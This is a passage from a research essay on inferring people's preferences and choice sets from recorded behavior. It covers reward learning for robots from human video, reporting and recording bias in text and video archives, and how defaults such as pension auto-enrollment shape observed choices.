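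Huang and colleagues added a bonus for exploring new situations and another for success. They tested the combined reward on ten simulated tasks in two sets, and it improved on the best competing method by 38 percent on one set and 35 percent on the other.

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, reward a robot for moving objects the way people do. They tracked points on the relevant objects in first-person videos of household tasks, and trained a model to predict where each point would go next. The reward for one step is

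r = Σ max(cos θ, 0), with the sum running over the tracked points,

where θ is the angle between a point's predicted and actual movement. A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction adds 1, a point that is 60 degrees off adds 0.5, and a point that is 90 degrees off or more adds nothing. A high score therefore means that the objects are moving as they usually do in the videos.

The researchers tested this reward on a real robot arm. For each task, the arm first learned from 10 demonstrations given by remote control, then practiced for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They compared the reward with VIP, an older reward based on the estimated time remaining until the scene matches a picture of the finished task.

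| Task | Success before practice | After practice with object-motion reward | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but still pulled back. VIP gave some reward for the movement, while the object-motion reward gave none because the microwave had not moved. The size of the object-motion reward's advantage is uncertain because each figure comes from only three training runs, and because VIP is a general model, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained theirs separately for each task.

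These methods learn almost entirely from success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, also use failed attempts. Their model takes a written instruction and one or two videos, and its training minimizes the sum of three errors:

total error = comparison error + progress error + success error.

The progress target rises from 0 to 1 over a successful clip, and the success target marks whether the task is complete. For the comparison, the model estimates which of two videos better fulfills the instruction. The better video may succeed where the other fails, show the right task where the other shows a different one, or play forward where the other is the same clip partly rewound. A high reward means the attempt looks far along in the instructed task.

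The training data contained over a million clips of robots and people. Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on 976 new clips from three institutions. They measured how closely the rewards' ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task matched the true order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training | Agreement with true order | Average reward gap between success and failure |
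|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons added, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The reward also helped a robot arm practice, raising its success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes. With the best earlier reward model, the arm reached 55 percent.

### Resemblance without rejected options

Suppose Ana and Ben each post a clip of themselves washing plates by hand, and the two clips look the same. Ana has an empty dishwasher just outside the shot, and Ben has never owned one, so only Ana's clip is some evidence of a preference for washing by hand. The first three methods use only the frames and, at most, a task label, so they would learn the same reward from both clips.

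The progress reward compares one frame with another from the same clip. Its only examples of bad behavior are expert frames in reverse order, such as a clean plate becoming dirty, which is not an alternative that Ana turned down. The object-motion reward compares the path of a plate with the path that plates usually take. Verghese and Atkeson call these predictions the "preferences" of the people in the videos, but they use the term to mean how objects tend to move at each step. People may move plates a certain way because they like to or because of where the sink is.

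A reward based on likelihood uses probabilities that the model learns from how often each thing happened in the videos. As with the share of diners who ate soup, we can't infer a ranking from these frequencies when the menus are unknown. This is true even though the reward looks more like a comparison, since the probabilities of all possible next frames must add up to one, as choice probabilities do in the logit formula. Huang and colleagues' version even gives a lower score to moments when experts often do different things, although that is when people are most likely to have had a choice.

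Liu and colleagues justify the progress reward by assuming which options the expert rejected. They show that the time left in a clip measures the distance to the goal if the expert always takes the quickest route. Every slower route then counts as one the expert could have taken and didn't. But someone who washes slowly because the warm water is pleasant, or who stops to answer the phone, isn't taking the quickest route.

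Robometer learns from explicit comparisons between clips, but the researchers' rules determine which clip is better. A person who drops a plate was probably trying not to. The failure shows a lack of skill or luck, and a success doesn't show that the person rejected dropping the plate as an option. Comparisons between tasks don't reveal a preference either. Given a clip of someone washing dishes by hand and another of someone loading a dishwasher, the model should favor whichever matches the instruction, so the ranking depends on whoever writes the instruction.

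### When someone has already chosen the task

Resemblance may be enough for robotics. If a robot's owner tells it to wash the dishes by hand, the instruction specifies the task, and a clip of someone doing it successfully shows how. The results with the microwave and the cloth are good evidence that this works. *AMPLIFY* (Collins, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. One model learns from videos what motion a task requires, and another learns from recordings of robots which commands produce that motion. Adding human videos without action labels improved the robots' performance by a factor of 1.4 on average.

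In the survey and position paper *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) also treat the reward as a measure of how well a task is going. They note that videos often show what the task is and whether it succeeded but rarely come with rewards, and they call for methods that infer progress and success from video and language. Such a method could be perfectly accurate without revealing why the person did the task.

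This defense works only if someone has chosen the task beforehand. Verghese and Atkeson found their clips by searching two large video collections for matching task labels. A researcher studying values wants to know why a person did one thing when another was possible, and task labels don't contain that information.

Even within a task, a lack of options for the people in the videos can distort what the robot learns. If they wash plates in a plastic bowl because their sinks have no plugs, an object-motion reward will encourage the robot to use a bowl even in a kitchen where the sink has a plug. A reward given only for clean plates would avoid this, but the robot would get no feedback until it had finished.

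In the dishwashing clip, the dirty pile shrinks and clean plates fill the rack. All four methods could probably help teach a robot to wash dishes by hand, but none would show whether the person would rather have used a dishwasher. The person may not have one, or it may be full, broken or too noisy for that time of night. The person may also have a working dishwasher and enjoy washing by hand. If designers used the learned reward to decide how a robot should clean dishes, the robot might wash them by hand even when the owner has an empty dishwasher and would much rather use it. Footage of the same kitchen before and after a broken dishwasher is repaired would be better evidence of what the person prefers.

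### Codes for unlabeled actions

Some researchers try to recover the missing actions themselves. A latent-action model takes two successive frames, o and o′, and compresses the change between them into a short code z. A second part of the model uses the earlier frame and the code to predict the later frame, ô′:

z = g(o, o′)

ô′ = f(o, z)

Training adjusts g and f to make ô′ as close as possible to o′. The code must be small, because otherwise it could contain a copy of the whole later frame. Ideally, similar acts in different clips, such as turning on two different taps, then get similar codes.

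*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes how a robot can use the codes. Researchers train a model to predict the code from the current frame, then use a much smaller set of recordings with known actions to translate codes into commands. According to *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), most such systems learn by copying the recorded behavior.

A code describes what changed, and the person may not have caused the change. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified version in which g and f are linear. It proves that when behavior is unrelated to the current frame, the code captures whatever varies most from one frame to the next. If a child running around behind the sink changes more of the picture than the person washing up, the code will mostly describe the child's movement. In the paper's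 simulations, labeling the true action in 1 percent of the data was enough to correct this.

Another finding is that the code contains little information about predictable behavior. If someone always turns off the tap after rinsing the last plate, the model can predict this from the frame alone and doesn't need the code. This is a problem for studying preferences, because the things people do without exception may include those they care about most.

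*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) proves that a single stream of video, however long, is generally not enough to determine the hidden actions. In one example, a film shows a television changing channels. Someone may be using a remote control, or the television may be faulty. Even if there is a remote, its effects are uncertain. If the next channel is news half the time and sport half the time, someone could be pressing two buttons equally often, but the buttons could be fully reliable or could each bring up the right channel only three-quarters of the time.

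Knowing who is watching can solve this problem. Schur proves that a researcher can recover the effects of each action and how often each viewer takes it, though not the actions' names. The proof requires that viewers' habits differ enough, that the researcher knows how many actions there are and has at least as many viewers as actions, and that each action has the same effects for everyone.

The learned reward measures how often people take an action, not whether they could take it. Applied to Ben's kitchen, which has no dishwasher, the method would find that Ben never loads one. It would find the same for someone who owns a dishwasher and refuses to use it. An action that nobody in the videos takes would not appear.

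Surveys from 2026 describe more basic difficulties in using these codes to control robots. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts latent actions among four main ways of learning from first-person video. The others convert human movements into robot data, extract signals such as hand positions, or use the video to train a robot's vision. The survey notes that images alone cannot fully determine the forces a task requires. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that actions estimated from video are usually too inaccurate for robots to learn delicate tasks by imitation.

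*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compared 41 design choices because earlier studies had tested them separately and under inconsistent conditions. It found that training a vision-language model on latent actions gives it a better starting point for learning to control a robot. Such progress makes it easier to identify and copy what people did, but it does not show what other options they had.

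### Generated futures as a choice set

A model that can predict the result of a code can also show things that never happened. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a latent-action model on a large collection of ordinary online videos. When they applied the code from a clip of someone entering a room to another clip, the model predicted a person entering there too. A researcher might hope to build a choice set by starting from the moment Ana picks up the first plate, trying many codes and listing the predicted results.

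Suppose a video model generates 100 futures from that moment. The person washes the plates by hand in 96, leaves the plates in the sink in three, and opens a dishwasher in one. These numbers depend on what people did in the training videos and on which videos people filmed and uploaded. If the researcher treats every generated future as an option, they will wrongly count using a dishwasher among the options for Ben, who doesn't have one. This kind of error did the most harm in Freedman and colleagues' grid worlds. If the researcher leaves out the rare futures, they will miss the dishwasher that Ana does have.

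A model can generate a realistic video of something the person could not have done. For example, it may show a broken dishwasher running normally, because a broken dishwasher can look just like a working one. The codes also contain little information about a person's abilities. Garrido and colleagues found that their codes mainly describe changes at particular places in the image, because the people and objects in ordinary videos share no common body that the model could learn to control. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) reports that latent actions can steer generated video, but that video models do not directly provide actions a robot can carry out or rewards for a task.

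Generated futures could still suggest options for a researcher to check. If one of them includes a dishwasher, the researcher can look for the machine elsewhere in the footage, or for another day when someone in the household used it. Latent codes could speed up the search by grouping similar acts across thousands of hours of unlabeled video. If a few labeled examples showed which codes correspond to hand washing and which to loading the dishwasher, the codes could also supply the repeated choices that Aguiar and Kashaev's method needs to estimate hidden choice sets.

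## Which behavior gets written down, filmed and uploaded

A video model can only learn from behavior that somebody filmed and uploaded. People seldom film themselves washing plates, but they often film birthdays, holidays and accidents. A behavior's share of an archive can therefore differ greatly from its share of people's lives, even if the archive shows every option those people had.

Behavior passes through four filters before a researcher sees it:

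- **Who appears in recordings.** Someone who keeps no diary and posts no videos leaves few traces.
- **Which of their acts someone records.** A family may film the birthday cake but not the next morning's toast.
- **Which recordings people publish.** Many clips stay on a phone, and people later delete some of those they post.
- **Which published recordings enter a dataset.** Researchers find only some of the clips and discard many of those they find.

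### The recording formula

Let f(b) be the true frequency of behavior b, and r(b) the chance that an instance of it passes all four filters. Then

share of b in the record = f(b) · r(b) / Σ f(b′) · r(b′), with the sum running over every behavior b′.

Suppose 1 percent of a million evenings include a special event, such as a birthday party, and people film half of those evenings but only one in a thousand ordinary ones. That gives 5,000 films of events and 990 of ordinary evenings, so events make up about 83 percent of the films.

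The footage alone cannot show how common an event is, because the amount of footage depends only on how often the event happens multiplied by the chance that it is recorded. Each row of this table would produce the same archive.

| True share of evenings with an event | Chance of filming an event, relative to an ordinary evening | Share of films that show an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 times as high | 83% |
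| 10% | 45 times as high | 83% |
| 50% | 5 times as high | 83% |
| 83% | The same | 83% |

As with the dinner footage, a larger archive would not help to choose between the rows. Differences in recording can also be large even if no single filter is extreme, because the filters' effects multiply. If each of the four filters makes one kind of event five times as likely to get through as another, that kind is 625 times as likely to end up in the archive.

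Knowing everyone's options does not solve this problem. Suppose people choose by the logit formula, and the chance of recording a choice depends only on the option chosen. Among recorded choices from menu C, the share of option i is then

exp(Vᵢ + ln rᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln rⱼ), with the sum running over every option j in C.

An analyst who ignores differences in recording rates will therefore mistake ln r for part of the utility. In the earlier logit example, commuters with a car walk on 10 percent of their trips. If they are ten times as likely to film a walk as any other trip, walking will appear in 10/19, or 53 percent, of the clips.

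Changes in recorded behavior over time can be more reliable than the proportions at any one time. If the bus fare rises and the chances of filming each bus ride and each walk stay the same, the ratio of bus rides to walks changes by the same factor in the clips as in the town.

### What people write about

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

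| More frequent phrase | Count | Less frequent phrase | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| "inhaled" | 984,613 | "exhaled" | 168,985 | 5.8 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 | 15.4 |

People inhale and exhale equally often, and most races have at least as many losers as winners. Word counts are a rough measure, since phrases such as "inhaled steroids" probably explain part of the difference between the counts for inhaling and exhaling. But such quirks of wording can't explain why murder is mentioned more often than breathing.

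For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme had official figures to compare with the text. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough recording rate.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text also covers other years and countries, so only the relative sizes mean much. By this measure, the average plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as the average car crash. Planes account for 23 percent of the mentions but only about 2 in 100,000 of the crashes.

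Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to what writers think readers need or want to know. Writers leave out what readers already expect, and they write more about things people value. A report on a forest fire will mention the houses that burned down but probably not the chipmunks that died.

People write more about some things because they care about them, but they write little about things that almost everyone wants and does, such as sleeping in a bed. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to how much people value something.

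Text also gives a distorted picture of who existed. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time.

Some sentences indirectly reveal what writers take for granted. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. A diarist who writes "we skipped the party this year" suggests that there is usually a party. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such sentences, but these sentences are also biased. For example, web text refers to a "plane that crashed" far more often than to a "plane that landed".

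### What captions leave out

Researchers can directly measure what people leave out of photo captions by comparing each caption with its photo. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, did this for 73 kinds of object in about 80,000 photos, using separate labels that listed the objects present. People mentioned the most frequently omitted object only about half as often as it appeared in the photos. Many of the omitted objects were small, but people also leave out typical details. For example, they may mention that a scooter is yellow but seldom mention that a banana is.

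Misra and colleagues trained a model to separate what a photo contains from what people think is worth mentioning. Ignoring captions that mention absent objects, their formula is

P(mentioned) = P(present) · P(mentioned, if present).

The model learned both parts from photos and captions, without the list of objects. On tags from the photo site Flickr, it performed twice as well as a standard classifier. This works because the photo still shows what the caption omits. If one caption omits a bicycle, the model can recognize the bicycle by learning from other photos whose captions mention one. If nobody filmed an evening, there is no image in which a model could find what was left out.

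Models trained on people's descriptions can reproduce the omissions in them. A language model learns how likely a sentence is to appear in text. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that this differs from how likely the event it describes is to happen, again using breathing as the example.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in models that process images and text. They searched two billion web captions for relevant keywords and checked samples by hand. Only about 0.1 percent of the captions described something as visibly absent from the photo or untrue of it, as in "a table with no chairs", while 3.2 percent contained the word "black".

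They then tested whether models could choose which of four captions correctly said what an object was not. Five versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on these web captions, were right 11.5 to 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 64.7 percent, and people got every question right. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. But in a comparison of 32 versions of OpenCLIP, larger models and more captions of the same kind hardly improved results on this task.

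Asking for the missing information was more effective. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions.

| Information in the caption | Standard instructions | Instructions that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Where objects are relative to each other | 8% | 14% |
| How many there are | 23% | 39% |
| What came before or comes after | 2% | 44% |
| What is absent or untrue | 2% | 52% |

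Reconstructing a choice set depends a good deal on knowing which options were missing. A caption for a video of Ben washing plates is unlikely to mention that the kitchen has no dishwasher. A researcher could ask annotators to look for one, but they could describe only what the camera filmed.

### Who posts and what they withhold

*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,745 American adults who use TikTok. Pew also examined the accounts of the 869 who shared their usernames. About half of users had never posted a video, and only 40 percent had public videos. The most active quarter had made 98 percent of the public videos, about 147 times as many per person as everyone else.

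Whether someone had posted was not significantly related to gender, education or political party, so adjusting for them would do little to correct the imbalance. People who post probably differ from other users in ways that are harder to measure. For example, they follow nearly four times as many accounts.

Many people also write things they never publish. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71 percent withheld at least one post or comment after starting to write it. According to HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds*, users withheld 33 percent of everything they might have posted.

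According to The Independent, the researchers counted a post as withheld if someone typed more than five characters and did not share it within ten minutes. That would include people interrupted by a phone call. The researchers did not collect the text, so the study shows that people withhold a lot but not which behavior they leave out. People withheld posts more often than comments, which suggests that the likely audience matters.

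Posts can also disappear after publication. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), Steel, Ruths and colleagues worked out how TikTok numbers its videos and requested every plausible number for one hour of April 10, 2024. Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, but only 5 million were still accessible when the researchers collected the data months later.

Across this hour and a sample of minutes from the same day, users or TikTok had deleted 23 percent of posts. Another 23 percent were visible only to their creators, though some of these may have been scheduled for later release. TikTok reports removing only about 1 percent of posts itself, so users probably made most of the deletions. The share of deleted posts grew from 12 percent after 26 days to 20 percent after 215 days, so an archive's contents depend on when a researcher collects it.

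### What a random sample of uploads contains

YouTube does not offer researchers a random sample of its videos, so McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, created one by guessing the codes that identify videos. Even with shortcuts, they needed more than a billion guesses to find each video. The sample eventually contained about 10,000 videos.

Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* that the median YouTube video has 41 views, 4 percent have no views, and only 4 percent have more than 10,000. Their sample included birthdays, homework, apartment board meetings and an advertisement for a used car. Many uploaders were evidently not seeking a large audience, so little-watched videos may show ordinary behavior better than popular ones do.

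Uploaded videos do not show behavior in proportion to how often people do it. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that nearly 30 percent of the videos the researchers classified by hand were about video games, while about 3 percent were religious. Games are probably overrepresented partly because a player can record one by pressing a button, whereas filming dinner requires finding somewhere to put the camera.

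Recording habits can change faster than the behavior itself. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) compared random samples of YouTube videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian, and found that people had uploaded more than half of the Hindi videos in 2023. They suggest that India's 2020 ban on TikTok led many makers of short videos to move to YouTube. Someone counting Hindi cooking videos on YouTube by year might conclude that people had started cooking much more, even if they had mainly switched sites.

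### How clips enter a dataset

Researchers usually find videos by searching for keywords, which favors popular videos. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, warn that such samples do not represent ordinary uploads. They also describe an audit of TikTok's tool for researchers. When the auditors requested random videos, more than 55 percent of the results came from Saturdays. A study of daily life based on these videos would greatly overrepresent what people do at weekends.

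The choice of tool also affects which videos researchers collect. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared TikTok's research tool with a commercial one, Apify, using the same hashtags and keywords. Apify returned videos with more views.

Many datasets also share one source, YouTube. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited 104 video datasets containing 1.13 million hours. Nearly a million of those hours came from YouTube, and less than 100,000 came from the next most common sources. Combining several datasets will therefore do little to correct for what people don't upload to YouTube.

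Developers then remove clips that are unsuitable for training. *SymphoMotion* (2026) describes a video generation system whose developers started with a million clips and kept 25,000. They removed clips with low scores for visual appeal, too much on-screen text or too little movement. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a similar process that removes clips with almost no motion or extreme motion.

These rules make sense for generating attractive video, but they exclude much of ordinary life. Someone reading on a sofa in a badly lit room would fail most of them. *Sekai2* (2026) restored some stationary scenes by a separate route because its motion filter would have removed them all. These made up 5,608 of the 80,211 new clips, or 7 percent. That percentage is a result of the selection rules, so it can't be used to estimate how much of life people spend sitting still.

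### Unusual options and the effect of the camera

Selective recording can make the problem of unknown options worse, because people often film what they do when their usual options are missing. Suppose 100 commuters take the bus whenever it runs. On one of 20 mornings, a strike stops the buses and everyone walks. The commuters film half of their 100 walks but only 1 percent of their 1,900 bus rides, leaving 50 clips of walking and 19 of bus rides.

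Walking therefore appears in 72 percent of the clips. An analyst who doesn't know about the bus strike will conclude that these commuters prefer walking, although every one of them took the bus whenever they could. Knowing that the buses had stopped would correct the mistake here, because the commuters walked only when they had no choice.

Fixed cameras are also preferable to uploaded clips for natural experiments such as strikes, because a strike changes what people choose to film as well as how they travel.

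People may also act differently because someone is filming. V7 Labs' *From Lifestyle VLOGs to Everyday Interactions* describes a dataset of videos in which people document their daily lives. The story in these videos tends to be aspirational, such as someone getting up at seven to black coffee and a dog, but the footage shows individual actions accurately. Such a video may be good evidence of how people pour coffee, which a robot needs to learn, but not of when they get up.

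Filming also changes the options. A person who usually orders takeout may cook when making a video, because the choice is now between being seen cooking and being seen with takeout. The video then partly shows how the person wants to appear. Publishing it is a further choice, and here the main alternatives are clear, because the person could have kept the video private or deleted it.

### Correcting for what is missing

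If researchers know the recording rates, they can weight the films by them, just as platforms weight clicks by the chance that a user saw an item. In the example of a million evenings, this gives the correct share for events, 1 percent. If they wrongly believed that people film one ordinary evening in 500, they would get about 2 percent. As with clicks, weighting cannot recover behavior that is never recorded.

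A random sample of YouTube shows how strongly keyword search favors popular videos, and the TikTok study shows how many posts stay online. Neither shows how much behavior was never filmed. Random sampling is also getting harder because YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests, according to Zheng and colleagues.

Time-use surveys, in which interviewers ask a random sample of people what they did during a day and for how long, can supply some of the missing frequencies. If such a survey found events on 1 percent of evenings, compared with 83 percent in the footage, it would show that people are about 500 times as likely to film an evening with an event as one without.

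Weighting the films by this figure only reproduces the survey's 1 percent. The films add details that surveys lack, such as what people do at a party or how a family divides the cooking. These details will be accurate only if the filmed evenings of each kind resemble the unfilmed ones, and they may not. People are probably more likely to film an ordinary dinner when the food looks good and nobody is arguing. Surveys also depend on memory and honesty, and a list of activities doesn't include the options a person turned down.

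Continuous recording deals more directly with the problem that people choose which moments to record. If a volunteer wears a head-mounted camera from waking until bedtime, eating toast is as likely to be recorded as eating birthday cake. The camera also films much of what the person could see, including things an ordinary clip might leave just out of frame, such as a dishwasher.

Filming people's whole day does not correct for who takes part. People who agree to it, and whose families agree too, may have unusual homes or unusually little to hide. Participants also need to be able to switch the camera off, and if they do so during arguments or while handling money, the footage again leaves out certain kinds of moments. Researchers can at least record when the camera was off, which shows how much is missing.

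The amount of footage is another limit. If 100 people each wear a camera for a week, they will record 700 evenings, of which about seven will include a special event. Seven evenings are enough to show that such events are rare, but too few to show much about how people behave at them. Uploaded videos show thousands of parties but hardly any ordinary evenings. A researcher could use the continuous recordings to estimate how often each behavior occurs and the uploads to study the rare ones, but would still have to allow for people behaving differently on camera.

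## Defaults and inaction

A camera that runs all day mostly films people leaving things as they are. They don't move the sofa, cancel the newspaper or reset the thermostat. This inaction is hard to interpret because people can get the default, the outcome of doing nothing, without making a decision. A diner has to order to get soup or steak, but a subscriber can receive the same newspaper for ten years without thinking about it.

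Suppose an employer puts all new staff into a pension plan that they can leave at any time, and two years later Mira is still in it. She may want the pension. She may prefer more take-home pay, but not enough to fill in the form. She may have meant to look at the plan and forgotten. She may have taken the employer's choice as advice. Or she may never have learned that she could leave, in which case leaving was in her feasible set but not in her choice set. The payroll records would be the same in all five cases.

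Many records show even less than that.

| Record | What it shows when someone does nothing | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded video | Almost nothing, since people seldom film themselves leaving things alone | The whole episode |
| Fixed camera | An object or routine that stays the same | Whether anyone thought of changing it |
| Platform log | No click, or a setting that never changes | Whether the person saw the setting, and often what the default was |
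| Location trace | A person staying at home | Anything the person decided not to go to |
| Payroll or insurance file | Who kept the default and who left it | The reasons |
| Text | Sometimes a reason for not acting | The times the writer never thought of acting |

### Keeping what one already has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested whether people favor an option merely because they already have it. They gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. In other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the cost of moving it was insignificant. Of the students who had inherited only money, 32 percent chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent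 of those who had inherited the bonds and 21 percent of those who had inherited another of the investments.

Two equations summarize the results for questions of this kind, where the neutral share is the percentage who choose an option when nobody has it yet:

share choosing an option they already have = 0.17 + 0.83 · neutral share

share choosing it when they have another = 0.83 · neutral share

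An option that 50 percent of people choose when neither option is the status quo would therefore be chosen by 58.5 percent when it is the status quo and by 41.5 percent when it is the alternative. The same figures would result if 17 percent of people kept whatever they had and everyone else chose as if there were no status quo.

The students had no money at stake, and many of the differences for individual options could have been due to chance. But *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with about 600 American participants, found strong support for the general pattern in three of four scenarios. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected a larger effect outside the laboratory, partly because their questionnaire always named the alternatives. In daily life, a person may not notice that there is a decision to make.

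They also studied real health insurance decisions at Harvard University. In 1980, 62 percent of enrolled employees had a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and several competing plans appeared over the next few years. New employees had to choose a plan, while existing employees could keep the one they had.

| Age | Share in the old plan, joined in 1985–86 | Share in the old plan, joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
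| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Fewer than 4 percent of employees switched plans in a typical year. About ten times as many would have had to switch for the longer-serving employees' plans to resemble those of the newcomers. Some longer-serving employees may have had good reason to stay, because the old plan let patients choose their own doctor and long-standing patients have more to lose by changing. When a cheaper version that kept this choice became available, 466 employees moved to it in one year.

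Costs and ignorance are less plausible explanations for inaction in a retirement fund for teachers. Every year, members could change how they divided their contributions between stocks and safer investments at no cost, and nearly all of those surveyed knew this. Only 28 percent had ever done so, although just a third considered their original choice an informed one and a quarter called it a guess. Their contribution records would show years of consistent behavior that had often begun with little thought.

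Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich at the same diner every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 the colleague ordered chicken salad instead, and was still ordering it every day when they wrote the article. They wondered whether the diner had run out of ham that day. If so, the colleague resembles the London commuters who found a better route only because a strike had closed their usual one.

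### Automatic enrollment in pensions

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from 401(k) plans, through which American employees save part of their pay for retirement. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its default on April 1, 1998. Employees hired before then had to sign up. The company enrolled everyone hired from then on unless they declined, and put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund.

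After 3 to 15 months with the company, 37 percent of the earlier group were saving, compared with 86 percent of the later group. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have made little difference. After 15 to 27 months, participation was 48.7 percent among employees who had waited a year to become eligible and 49.4 percent among those who had become eligible sooner.

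Automatic enrollment also narrowed the differences in participation between pay levels, from a range of 13 to 68 percent under the old default to 80 to 95 percent under the new one. An analyst with records from before the change might conclude that some pay groups cared much more than others about retirement, but might conclude from the later records that nearly everyone cared.

The default affected how much people saved as well as whether they saved. If it had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53 percent of the later group would have contributed 3 percent of their pay. The actual figure was 65 percent, so the default apparently led around 12 percent of employees to contribute 3 percent when they would otherwise have chosen another rate.

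Large effects on participation are common. A review of earlier research by Laibson, Madrian and Choi reports increases of 26 to 91 percentage points.

### Why people stay, and for how long

Madrian and Shea attributed their results partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tried to separate some of the possible causes by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 percent to whatever employees saved. Further tests suggested that the default worked mainly because comparing savings plans takes mental effort and because people tend to give too much weight to the present.

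If changing a default is a nuisance, people should be more willing to do it when the default is far from what they want. Choukhmane (2019), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, tested this with 159,216 new employees at 86 American firms that had raised their automatic contribution rate. Participation fell by nearly one percentage point for each percentage point added to the rate. Someone who wants to save 1 percent of their pay might accept a default of 3 percent but opt out at 6 percent. If the default had instead shifted people's idea of a sensible rate, a higher default should have made them less likely to opt out. Similarly, Laibson and colleagues found that only a quarter of employees were still at an unusually high default of 12 percent after a year.

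These results suggest that people who keep a default don't find it bad enough to change. They don't show whether the obstacle is paperwork, thought or attention, because Choukhmane's cost of acting includes all three. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) shows that the default that serves people best, and the size of its benefits, depend on which explanation one assumes.

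People may also act after a short record has ended. Choukhmane compared employees hired just before and just after 34 firms introduced automatic enrollment. By the end of the first year, the median employee who had to sign up had saved nothing, while the median automatically enrolled employee had saved about 3 percent of a year's salary. By the end of the third year, the medians were about equal, but the gap remained among people who saved little.

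In British data on 107,795 people who had changed jobs, those whose previous employer had been required to enroll them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join a voluntary savings plan at their next firm. Choukhmane attributes the difference to the savings they already had, which reduced their need to save more.

In Choukhmane's model, employees can catch up, so a cost of about $250 each time they change their contribution rate is enough to explain their inertia. Earlier estimates, which did not allow for catching up, were in the thousands of dollars. The published version (Choukhmane 2025) also finds that automatic enrollment has a smaller effect on savings after 36 months than after 12. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues also accounted for people who change jobs and withdraw their savings, and estimated across nine plans that automatic enrollment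 raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income.

Many employees who did not sign up in the first year may have intended to start later, but an analyst with records from only that year might conclude that they had little interest in retirement.

### Comparing choices under two defaults

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a way to infer some preferences without knowing why people stay with a default. The method requires data on similar people who faced different defaults. Let H be the share who take an option when it is the default, and L the share who take it when it is not.

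At Madrian and Shea's company, L was 37 percent. These employees signed up when doing nothing would have left them out. H was 86 percent, so 14 percent left the plan when doing nothing would have kept them in. If a default never drives anyone away from the option it favors, the people who signed up would also have stayed in the plan under automatic enrollment. Likewise, the people who left would not have signed up under the old rules. Both groups would have made the same choice under either default, which gives

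share who choose consistently = L + 1 − H

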